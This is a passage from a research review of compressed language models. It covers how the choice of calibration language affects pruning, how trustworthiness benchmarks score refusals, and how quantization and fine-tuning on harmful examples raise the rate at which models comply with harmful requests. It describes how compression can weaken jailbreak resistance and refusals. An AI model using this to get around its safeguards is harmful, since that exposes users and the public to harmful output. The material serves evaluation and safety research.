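The following table shows how many more points the models lost in Lithuanian than in English, averaged over all four models and both sources:

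| Calibration text | 25% of experts removed | 50% of experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| half of each | 5.6 | 6.2 |

About 20 of the 23.5 points therefore came from the choice of calibration language. The other 3 probably arose because pruning damages Lithuanian ability more easily. Even with Lithuanian calibration, questions that a model had answered correctly in both languages before pruning were more often answered wrongly in Lithuanian afterward. The gaps at 50% are harder to interpret because some models were reduced to guessing in both languages, which makes the gap small. Even with Lithuanian calibration text, removing half the experts lowered Lithuanian scores by 6 to 15 points.

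Calibrating on Lithuanian text did little harm to the models' English. They predicted English text slightly less well, but their English reading scores averaged 2.5 points higher than after English calibration. Part of that difference may come from a single bad result, Gemma 4's 19.7-point drop in English after calibration on English Wikipedia text.

When answering in Lithuanian, the pruned models switched to English in the middle of an answer, invented word forms, garbled accented letters and failed to stop. These faults would be obvious to a Lithuanian user, but testing only in English would have revealed almost none of them.

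Earlier studies of expert pruning had mostly found that English calibration text was good enough. Rasymas and Kvedaras point out that those studies used languages with plenty of training data. In one of them, on gpt-oss-20b, English and Traditional Chinese text led to nearly the same choice of experts.

### Shared and language-specific weights

A common explanation is that a multilingual model has some weights that serve every language and others that serve only one or a few. Text in any language would then use the shared weights, but only Lithuanian text would show which weights matter for Lithuanian. The two-weight example applies here, with an input that is active in only one language.

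Kurz and colleagues split each layer's activations in Llama-3-8B into a part common to all seven languages and a part that differs between them, then measured how much SparseGPT changed each. Calibrating in the target language reduced the change to the language-specific part, most clearly in the last layer. The change to the common part was about the same whatever the calibration language. If fluency depends mainly on the language-specific part, and knowledge and reasoning mainly on the common part, this would explain why calibrating in the target language improved perplexity more reliably than task scores. The experiment did not test what either part does, so this explanation is an interpretation.

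When SparseGPT was calibrated separately in English, German and Chinese, the weights it deleted from some of the largest weight matrices overlapped most in the middle layers and less in the early and late ones. Neurons that responded mainly to one language were rarely active, but produced large outputs when they were. A calibration set with little text in that language therefore makes them look unimportant.

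English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90 to 94% of the same experts, so most experts seem to be shared, but the exceptions mattered a great deal. In the last layers, 55 to 72% of the model's expert selections for Lithuanian text went to just eight experts, compared with 19 to 39% for English. Pruning with English calibration removed some of those eight.

Two other findings are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the theory, in which text in any language exercises the shared weights equally well. Calibrating on Japanese text halved a model's score in mathematics, and calibrating on Swahili text lowered its score on French exam questions by 13.5 points. Kurz and colleagues likewise found that Swahili was usually among the worst calibration languages for tests in other languages.

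One possible reason is that a model has to know a language fairly well before text in that language can exercise the shared weights properly. The unpruned models in the Lithuanian study answered 74 to 91% of the Lithuanian reading questions correctly, and calibrating on Lithuanian did not harm their English reading. On the same test in Swahili, the unpruned Llama-3-8B scored 47% and Aya-23-8B only 32%. Calibrating only on a language the model barely knows may therefore be risky, and mixing in better-known languages is probably safer. The result for the ten-language mixture fits this idea. The mixture contained as much Swahili as English, and with GPTQ it gave Llama a Swahili perplexity of 7.2, compared with 8.7 for English alone and 9.6 for Swahili alone.

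## Trustworthiness measured on several dimensions

A compressed model that still answers exam questions correctly may have become ruder, more prejudiced or more likely to repeat private information. Researchers group these behaviours under trustworthiness and test each kind, or dimension, separately. Most studies of compressed models take their questions from DecodingTrust, a 2023 test collection with eight dimensions, or TrustLLM, a 2024 collection with six.

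### What the tests measure

| Dimension | A typical test |
|---|---|
| toxicity | The model answers prompts that invite abuse, and a classifier rates the answers. |
| stereotypes | The model says whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement about a group. |
| privacy | Someone mentions personal details in a conversation, and a later prompt asks for them. |
| fairness | The model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, and researchers compare its errors for men and women. |
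| ethics | The model judges whether an action is wrong, sometimes after an excuse such as "But it was accidental." |
| truthfulness | The model answers questions that invite common misconceptions. |
| robustness | The model does a familiar task on text with altered wording or in an unusual style. |

DecodingTrust has separate dimensions for robustness to altered wording, unfamiliar material and misleading examples in the prompt, but none for truthfulness. TrustLLM has a truthfulness dimension and a safety dimension that includes refusal of harmful requests. Earlier comparisons of compression methods covered much less. LLMCBench used only TruthfulQA and a set of adversarially altered sentences to measure trustworthiness, as von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) point out in *UNICOMP*.

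A dimension's score usually averages several sub-scores. One common measure of fairness is the equalized odds difference,

max( |TPR(men) − TPR(women)|, |FPR(men) − FPR(women)| ),

where TPR is the share of high earners the model correctly labels as high earners, and FPR is the share of low earners it wrongly labels that way. A value of zero means that the model makes both kinds of error equally often for men and women. It doesn't mean that the model makes few errors.

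### What a refusal counts as

Models often decline to answer these questions, and the scoring rules treat refusals in different ways. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, the first broad study of compressed models on these dimensions, used the following rules:

| Test | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|
| robustness to altered wording | counts as a wrong answer |
| privacy | counts as safe |
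| fairness | counts as a prediction of low income |
| ethics | counts as recognizing that the action is wrong |
| toxicity | the classifier rates the refusal itself, which is rarely toxic |
| stereotypes | raises the score, because the model has not agreed |

A model that refused everything would therefore do very well on privacy and toxicity and fail the test of altered wording. It would also look perfectly fair. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of men with high incomes and 60% of women with high incomes, a gap of 20 points. If it refuses half of all questions at random, the rates fall to 40% and 30% and the gap shrinks to 10 points, and if it refuses every question, the gap is zero.

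An 8-bit version of Llama 2 13B Chat scored as fairer because it refused to answer more than half of the income questions. On the stereotype test, the model refused so often when told to be rude or hateful that it scored better than it did under polite instructions.

Scoring rules also differ between studies. DecodingTrust originally left refused ethics questions out of the score, so two models could be graded on different questions. Hong and colleagues changed this rule, but a later study of low-rank compression again scored only the answered questions. Ethics scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

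### The first broad study

Hong and colleagues compressed Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna (a chat model built on the first LLaMA), each with 13 billion weights. They used magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda to prune in the 2:4 pattern, and GPTQ and AWQ to quantize to 8, 4 and 3 bits. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU for comparison.

Quantizing to 8 bits lowered scores by less than 3 points on every dimension. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions, and the affected dimensions varied between models. On Llama 2 Chat, all three pruning methods tended to raise and lower the same scores, though by different amounts. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text, so much of this pattern probably comes from pruning itself.

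At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat fell no more than 5 points below the original on any dimension, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and 62.8 with AWQ. Much of the GPTQ gain came from questions with an added excuse, which the original model often accepted. Refusals counted as correct on those questions, but the 4-bit model refused less often, so refusals can't explain the improvement.

The gain from moderate quantization was absent at 8 bits and gone again at 3 bits, and such gains tended to appear where the original model did badly. Hong and colleagues' suggestion that moderate quantization can bring out hidden abilities therefore seems too generous. Llama 2 Chat started with a lower ethics score than the version without chat training. It may have given competing answers nearly equal probability on many questions, so that small changes in its weights changed its answers.

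The 3-bit results were much worse, especially with GPTQ:

| Llama 2 13B Chat at 3 bits | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| change in general knowledge | about −8 points | about −3 points |
| largest loss on any dimension | about −50 points (toxicity) | about −10 points (fairness) |
| MT-Bench score (7.00 before compression) | 2.89 | 6.42 |

The GPTQ version answered about 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test despite an instruction to avoid toxic content. The models at higher precision answered between 10% and 60%, depending on the type of prompt. The GPTQ version also lost about 30 points on robustness to unfamiliar material, partly because it wrote "neg" or nothing where the test required "negative".

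Both failures suggest that the model had stopped following instructions. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 10, support this explanation. They also qualify the study's conclusion that ordinary performance tests cannot reveal the damage. MMLU missed most of it because choosing among four options requires little instruction-following, but running MT-Bench would have shown that the model was broken.

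### Redrawing the calibration sample

Hong and colleagues repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit experiments with three random calibration samples. With 4-bit GPTQ, the scores for fairness, ethics and robustness to misleading examples varied by more than 5 points. At 3 bits, the variation reached 15 points. The model, method and precision were the same each time, so they attribute the variation mainly to the sample.

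In Williams and Aletras's experiments, redrawing the calibration sample for 4-bit GPTQ barely changed average accuracy on short tests. Averaging over ten tests smooths out some variation, but probably not enough to explain why trust scores varied so much more. Trust tests may be more sensitive, because a small change in a model's tendency to refuse can alter hundreds of answers.

MMLU scores did not predict which calibration samples would lead to poor trustworthiness scores, and no sample was best on every dimension. Among the 3-bit AWQ models, a high score for robustness to unfamiliar material came with a much worse score on stereotypes.

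Three samples give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the 22-point rise in ethics is too large to dismiss as sampling noise. A difference of 3 or 4 points between two methods, each run once, is weak evidence that the methods differ.

### Harmless because it is broken

A damaged model can also score better on toxicity. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned and quantized Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They used four pruning methods, at sparsities from 10% to 60%, and three quantization methods.

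As pruning increased, the models wrote less fluent English, and the classifiers rated it less toxic and less disrespectful. Under heavy magnitude pruning, both scores fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. A toxicity score is therefore hard to interpret without a check that the model still writes sensible sentences.

Bias in choosing between people didn't disappear in the same way. Xu, Gupta and colleagues tested it with UnQover, which asks which of two people better fits a description when the text gives no clue, and with BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. Apart from the magnitude-pruned models, bias stayed about the same or rose as pruning increased. The effects differed from group to group, with no clear pattern.

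Part of a rise in measured bias can come from guessing. BBQ has two kinds of questions. In the ambiguous ones, the right answer is "unknown", and the bias score is

(stereotyped answers) / (all answers).

A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, while one that picks randomly among the three options scores about a third. Its score is worse even though it has no preference for either group. In the other questions, the text gives the answer, and the formula leaves out "unknown" responses:

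(stereotyped answers) / (stereotyped + anti-stereotyped answers).

Random guessing should not raise or lower this score if each group is the right answer equally often. Bias rose with pruning on these questions too, which is better evidence of a real shift towards stereotypes.

Training a model to follow instructions almost eliminated toxic output but did not reduce bias. Before compression, the 13-billion-weight Tülu 2 had a slightly higher BBQ bias score than Llama 2, 8.4 against 7.2. A study that measures only toxicity could therefore miss prejudiced choices made by a polite model. Quantization left toxicity and bias mostly unchanged. Pruning began to change the models' behaviour substantially at around 40% sparsity.

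### Does ability predict trustworthiness?

Von Rad and colleagues tested whether a compressed model that keeps its abilities also keeps its trustworthiness. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They measured how much trustworthiness the compressed models retained on 30 datasets from TrustLLM.

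Across 17 compressed models, retained ability correlated strongly with retained truthfulness, robustness and ethics (rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90), but not significantly with fairness (0.36), privacy (0.33) or safety (−0.04). Von Rad and colleagues conclude that performance tests provide little information about the last three. However, with 17 models a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so fairness and privacy may still be moderately related to retained ability.

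A larger problem is that the study scores each dimension by averaging the retention of its parts, which can hide a severe loss in one of them. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, fell from 87.0 to 37.0. Safety retention was still 84.4% because the other two parts of the safety score rose slightly.

The jailbreak scores may be unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak answers. Several scores are also identical to two decimal places. For example, AWQ scores 77.85 on both models, and three pruned versions of Llama all score 90.97. Some of these repeats may be copying errors.

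The fairness figures are inconsistent on the income test. The results table marks lower scores as better, but the retention calculation counts Llama's fall from 69.7 to 5.7 under AWQ as a loss, so either the label or the calculation is wrong. This fall accounts for nearly all of Llama's reported loss of fairness. Overall retention was 67.5%, while the other two parts of the measure retained 100% and 94%.

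The privacy score adds two measures of leaked information without reversing them, so leaking less lowers a model's score. SparseGPT at 50% sparsity reduced both kinds of leakage in Llama, but its privacy retention was only 82.0%. Reversing the two measures raises it to 93.3%. The weak correlations for privacy and fairness may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

The figures for the other three dimensions are easier to trust, and they favour quantization:

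| Retention (%) | Truthfulness | Robustness | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantized to 4 or 8 bits, both models | 91–95 | 97–104 | 96–100 |
| Llama, Wanda in the 2:4 pattern | 56 | 73 | 72 |
| Qwen, Wanda in the 2:4 pattern | 87 | 97 | 92 |

The same study found that even 8-bit quantization can greatly reduce accuracy on BBQ. SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights, lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.2% to 56.8%, even though its MMLU score fell by less than 3 points. Qwen's BBQ accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.6%. BBQ has more than 58,000 questions, so losses this large cannot be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Hong and colleagues found almost no harm at 8 bits, but they rounded only the weights and did not use BBQ.

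### Compressed models and small models

People who need a small model can compress a larger one or use a model that was small from the start. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on four TrustLLM dimensions. They calibrated every compressed model on WikiText-2.

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
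| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit AWQ | 73.8 | 39.0 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.5 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |

The weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model at 4 bits take up somewhat less memory than those of a 0.5-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The quantized model scored about 12 points higher on average than either small model in the table, and two other small models scored below 48. Lin, Zhu and colleagues say that quantized models score higher on every dimension, but SmolLM2 scored 8 to 10 points higher on privacy.

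An average over four dimensions can hide large losses in some of them, as the pruning results show. Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ethics score from 81.3 to 59.6 and its robustness score from 71.6 to 47.3. Its fairness score doubled, from 36.0 to 72.0, so the average fell by only 4.2 points. Without fairness, the average would have fallen by 17.7 points. A model that has lost much of its ability can look fair because it no longer distinguishes well between people.

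Lin, Zhu and colleagues' quantization results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues. GPTQ had a higher average than AWQ in five of six comparisons, and going down to 3 bits lowered two Qwen models' scores by less than 2 points. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues used newer models and did not measure toxicity, the dimension on which 3-bit GPTQ had failed most severely in Hong and colleagues' results. Most of the gaps between GPTQ and AWQ were only a few points, and a different calibration sample might have reversed some of them.

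### Two kinds of privacy

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found in *Decomposed Trust* that low-rank compression, which splits large weight tables into smaller ones, had opposite effects on two kinds of privacy. They tested three methods of this compression on Llama 2 13B, a model without chat training.

The first test gave the models text from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and measured how often they completed an email address from memory. The compressed models did so at most 0.79% of the time, compared with a baseline of 3.99%. This comparison overstates the improvement because the baseline matches the study's own figure for a version of the model trained further on mathematics. The plain model leaked addresses 1.91% of the time, so the compressed models still leaked less.

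In the second test, the personal details appeared earlier in the conversation. The original model repeated them in 5.7% of cases, while the compressed models did so in 26% to 57%. Both results make sense if compression removes memorized text but leaves the simpler ability to copy from the prompt intact.

Asante and colleagues attribute the second result to damaged safety mechanisms. Their argument is mathematical. They write the internal signal that triggers a refusal as a sum of components, Σ λₖuₖ, one for each direction in a weight table. Compression keeps only the first r′ of r directions, so the part of the signal it loses has size

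λ²ᵣ′₊₁ + … + λ²ᵣ.

This shows that compression can weaken a refusal signal, but not that it did so here. The original model refused only 2.4% of these requests. Even if compression had turned every refusal into a leak, leakage would have risen by 2.4 points, but it rose by at least 20. When the prompt included examples of refusals, one compressed model refused as often as the original, about 49% of the time, yet it leaked 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the original. Most of the extra leaks must therefore have replaced answers that were neither refusals nor disclosures.

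Calibration text is unlikely to have caused the leakage. Plain singular value decomposition uses only the model's weights, and it had the highest leakage of the three methods at both compression levels when the prompt gave no examples.

The compressed models also did worse on ethics, with losses of up to 40% when the prompt gave no examples. Fairness declined under two of the three methods. Resistance to altered wording often improved, but the study measured this as the drop in accuracy from normal to altered text, and a model that already does badly on normal text has less accuracy to lose.

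### Bias shifts that cancel out

Averaging a bias measure over groups can hide changes, even when the measure is sound. Wu and colleagues used BBQ and WinoBias to measure bias in the same compressed models they tested on common and rare facts. In WinoBias, the model has to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations stereotypically associated with men or women.

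After quantization to 3 bits with OmniQuant, stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points in the male group and fell by about 4 in the female group, so the overall change was close to zero. Removing 15% of the layers with ShortGPT raised stereotyped choices by about 7 points in the male group and lowered them by about 9 in the female group. A general shift towards male-associated answers may explain both changes, since it would make choices more stereotyped in the male group and less so in the female group.

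Changes for narrower groups were larger but less certain. After SparseGPT pruning in the 2:4 pattern, Llama's stereotyped choices for the word "secretary" fell by 53.1 points, while the overall score fell by 2.2. The 95% confidence interval for "secretary" runs from a fall of 14.1 points to a fall of 77.7. For questions about Down's syndrome, one pruned Qwen model showed a rise of 37.5 points, but the interval includes zero. Wu and colleagues present these as the worst cases among many groups, and the largest change in a long list of noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect.

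The shifts between men and women are based on more data. Wu and colleagues also cite 2026 studies by Hua and colleagues, Marcuzzi and colleagues, and Rath and Maliakkal that found changes in particular groups even when averages were stable.

### One calibration source at a time

The studies comparing pruning with quantization agree that 4-bit or 8-bit weight quantization usually preserves these behaviours better than removing half the weights. There is no such agreement on whether GPTQ or AWQ is safer, or on whether compression makes models more or less fair.

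These studies provide much less evidence about the effect of calibration text. Lin, Zhu and colleagues used only WikiText-2, and Wu and colleagues used only C4. Hong and colleagues redrew their calibration samples but did not compare sources. A loss that appears in all of these studies could be an unavoidable effect of compression or could come from calibrating on ordinary web pages and encyclopedia articles, which contain few of the situations the trust tests create.

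Von Rad and colleagues came close to distinguishing between the two explanations. They replaced the default calibration text with mathematics and science questions, which raised pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55.0%. The same text lowered the HellaSwag score of a 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen from 79.6% to 54.7%, a surprisingly large drop because AWQ usually depends little on its calibration text. They did not repeat the trust tests on these models, so the effect of the new text on privacy, fairness or safety is unknown.

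## Refusal after quantization

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. To test whether a quantized model still does, researchers send it a list of such requests and measure the attack success rate, which is the share it complies with. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, 4-bit GPTQ more than halved Llama's score for resisting jailbreaks, which gives some reason for concern, although these scores may be unreliable. Most studies use another language model or a list of keywords to identify refusals, so all such figures are approximate.

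### Why ordinary scores can miss the loss

Most post-training methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs on the calibration text. Suppose that harmful requests push the inputs of a layer along a direction v (a vector of length 1), and that later layers use this signal to trigger a refusal. If quantization changes a row of weights by c along v, the layer-wise objective charges

c² Σ (v·x)²,

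where the sum covers all calibration tokens. Encyclopedia articles and web pages contain few harmful requests, and almost none in the format of a chat. If the text hardly ever activates v, the sum is close to zero, and a large error along v costs almost nothing. GPTQ's corrections can even increase that error.

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (PTQ stands for post-training quantization), Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about a model's final predictions. Safety training changes those predictions a lot in a few places and very little elsewhere, so a quantized model can match the chat model on most text while drifting back towards the version without safety training.

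Refusal can also depend on a single token. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 88% of the time, and quantization cuts this to 38%. Even if one in every 1,000 tokens of a test text began such a refusal, perplexity would rise only from 7 to about 7.006. WikiText contains practically no refusals, so the change wouldn't affect perplexity measured on it.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined the activations of small models before and after 4-bit quantization. The neurons that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But the ratio was about the same whether or not a model had lost its refusals, and the activation direction associated with refusal barely changed in any model.

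### Fine-tuning in the Q-resafe evaluation

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, then proposed a way to repair the damage to refusal. The test requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. Before quantization, Llama complied with 0.3% of the requests and Gemma with 9.2%.

Three of the four methods train the model on example conversations as part of quantization. AQLM replaces small groups of weights with entries from a learned table and then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT trains all the weights while rounding them, and QLoRA trains a small add-on to a quantized model. Chen and colleagues ran each method with ordinary conversations from a collection called UltraChat, and with two sets of harmful examples. They also fine-tuned the unquantized model on the harmful sets. The attack success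 rates for Llama were:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary conversations (%) | Indirectly harmful examples (%) | Directly harmful examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unquantized, fine-tuned | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| 4-bit AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| 4-bit LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The steep rise with harmful data is mostly an effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised the unquantized model's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% or 68.2%. With a larger directly harmful set, the unquantized model reached 80.3% and the 4-bit AQLM model 81.9%. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the answers in its examples, whereas GPTQ and AWQ do not train it to imitate their calibration text. The table therefore doesn't show that harmful passages in an ordinary calibration set would have a similar effect.

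The rise to between 16.9% and 18.5% with AQLM and LLM-QAT is harder to explain, because Chen and colleagues report no results for an unquantized model fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. They cite earlier work in which even slight fine-tuning weakened safety. Their 8-bit results suggest that rounding caused little of the rise. Rounding is far finer at 8 bits than at 4, yet the rates were 17.1% for AQLM, 15.1% for LLM-QAT and 41.7% for QLoRA. Precision mattered more below 4 bits, where AQLM's rate rose to 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2.

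Different system prompts may also explain some of the rise. Chen and colleagues report that they used system prompts designed to produce safe answers when testing models that had not been fine-tuned. The models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations received a system prompt that told them to follow the user's instructions. The 0.3% baseline may therefore come from an easier test.

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so its results should be the most relevant to ordinary quantization. The figure that stands out is an attack success rate of 42.4% for 4-bit Llama, but it is not comparable with 0.3%. Chen and colleagues measured it after changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token, and the unquantized model also complied far more often under those settings. Their discussion compares 42.4% with 29.8%, but the results table shows that the two figures belong to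 different settings:

| Sampling setting | Unquantized Llama (%) | 4-bit AWQ (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the one that gave 42.4% | 25.1 | 42.4 | 17.3 |
| the one that gave 29.8% | 29.8 | 37.1 | 7.3 |

4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points across all six settings, and 8-bit AWQ raised it by 3.4 to 15.9 points. On Gemma, the two increases were almost identical. Since 8-bit rounding hardly changes the weights, some other difference between the original and quantized runs may have contributed.

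In a separate comparison by bit width, attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time after 4-bit AWQ, apparently with ordinary sampling. Chen and colleagues list AWQ as needing no assisting dataset, but it does use calibration text, which they did not vary. Ordinary performance fell only slightly after 4-bit AWQ, from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

### Differences between methods and models

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, used more recent quantization methods and a harder test. They selected 1,067 English prompts that a model would probably decline to answer directly, and had a larger language model judge whether each answer was safe. The judge matched human raters on 92% of the examples where the raters had agreed on a label.

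They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they describe as having had no safety training. Besides AWQ and AQLM, they used QUIK, which extends GPTQ and keeps the most important weights at 16 bits, and QuIP#, which smooths out unusually large weights before rounding. The shares of safe answers were:

| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
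| unquantized | 16 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3 | 70.1 |

A quantization method's safety on one model is a poor guide to its safety on another. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. Chance is unlikely to explain that reversal, because with about 1,000 prompts the difference between a quantized model and its original has a standard error of only 1 to 2 points.

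Human raters also assessed some of the Llama versions. With 2-bit QuIP#, the share of answers they considered safe fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. About half of that drop came from unsafe answers, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The automatic judge rated more of the same model's answers as safe (84.3%) than the human raters did.

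Llama lost only 4 points here with AQLM at 2 bits, whereas in the Q-resafe evaluation AQLM at 4 bits raised the attack success rate by 18 points. The models and tests differ, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that fine-tuning or test conditions caused much of that increase. Kharinaev and colleagues don't report their calibration sets, so it's unclear from their results how much the calibration text contributed.

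They also found that multiple-choice questions about safety are a poor test of refusal, because a model can recognize the safe option and still comply with a harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B and a public version of it with refusals deliberately removed both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a large set of such questions. But only 63.3% of the modified version's written answers were safe, compared with 93.1% of the original's.

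The main results of Wee and colleagues have the same problem, because they come from SafetyBench, which measures knowledge about safety rather than refusal. The tested models had 4-bit weights and activations and were calibrated on WikiText. The strongest existing method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62.6% to 57.5%, while a different objective with the same calibration text lowered it to 60.1%. The size of the loss therefore did not depend on the calibration text alone.

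### Large losses with stable quality scores

Kadadekar asked whether good quality scores make safety tests unnecessary for a quantized model. The study covered six models with up to 7 billion weights, quantized with llama.cpp's formats from 8 bits down to 2 and with AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. Its quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models, refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by less than 2 points or improved:

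| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

llama.cpp's formats did far less damage. When a language model judged the answers, the largest change in refusal for any of the six models was 2.7 points with the main 4-bit format and 16.4 with the 2-bit format. By the same measure, the largest changes were 56.8 points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ.

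The results suggest that the calibration text did not cause this gap. GPTQ depends on its calibration text much more than AWQ does, so unsuitable text should have hurt GPTQ more. For the three models the table lists with both methods, however, the losses are within about 6 points of each other.

The gain of more than 8 points in BERTScore is also suspicious, since rounding shouldn't improve a model's answers that much. Kadadekar combined earlier llama.cpp tests with newer runs of AWQ and GPTQ, using different software for each. If the prompts reached the models in different formats, that could have changed both the quality scores and the refusals. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed the pattern of lost refusals, but it couldn't detect a difference in how the models received their prompts. The results are good evidence that quality scores can miss a large loss of refusal, but the evidence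 about what caused the loss is weak.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with adding random noise to its weights. They sent each version harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and counted compliance in three ways: with HarmBench's own classifier, with the Llama Guard 3 classifier, and by searching for stock refusal phrases.

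| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WikiText perplexity | Attack success, HarmBench classifier (%) | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 (%) | Attack success, phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| weaker noise | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| stronger noise | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |

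Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less than the weaker noise but weakened refusal more. Stronger noise and 4-bit rounding of both weights and activations led to almost the same perplexity, but attack success rates differed by 10 to 22 points. Perplexity therefore predicts refusal poorly, even among damaged versions of a single model.

A quantizer that shapes its errors to do less damage on ordinary text would produce this pattern, as the argument about the layer-wise objective predicts. But rounding also differs from random noise in other ways that could produce it. Comparing a calibrated method with plain rounding at the same precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

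### NormalFloat and other data-free methods

NormalFloat (NF4) is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. It uses no calibration text, so any refusals a model loses under it must have another cause. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied NF4 to six models and sent each one 100 harmful prompts.

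They report how many answers changed between refusal and compliance, and how many of those changes were lost refusals. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, subtracting one from the other gives the number of refusals gained:

| Model with NF4 | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
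| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Every model complied with some requests it had previously refused, so quantization can remove individual refusals without any calibration text. But the total number of refusals fell only in Gemma-2-2B, and a drop of three in 100 could easily be chance. Li, Huang and colleagues' NF4 results don't support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) says more cautiously that quantization can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

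Li, Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of several words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". An answer that complied but added a warning would count as a refusal, so some of the apparent gains may not be real.

Chen and colleagues also tested data-free methods and found higher attack success rates: 19.2% with the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), 23.9% with NF4 and 35.2% with FP4. They don't state the model or the sampling settings. If these are Llama results with ordinary sampling, NF4 led to a higher attack success rate than AWQ, which had 17.4%. NF4 and FP4 differ by 11 points although both are 4-bit formats that use no calibration text, so the choice of number format may matter a good deal.

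The three 2026 studies that measured refusal tested only models from 2024 or earlier, none with more than about 8 billion weights. Newer or larger models may behave differently.

### Isolating the effect of the text

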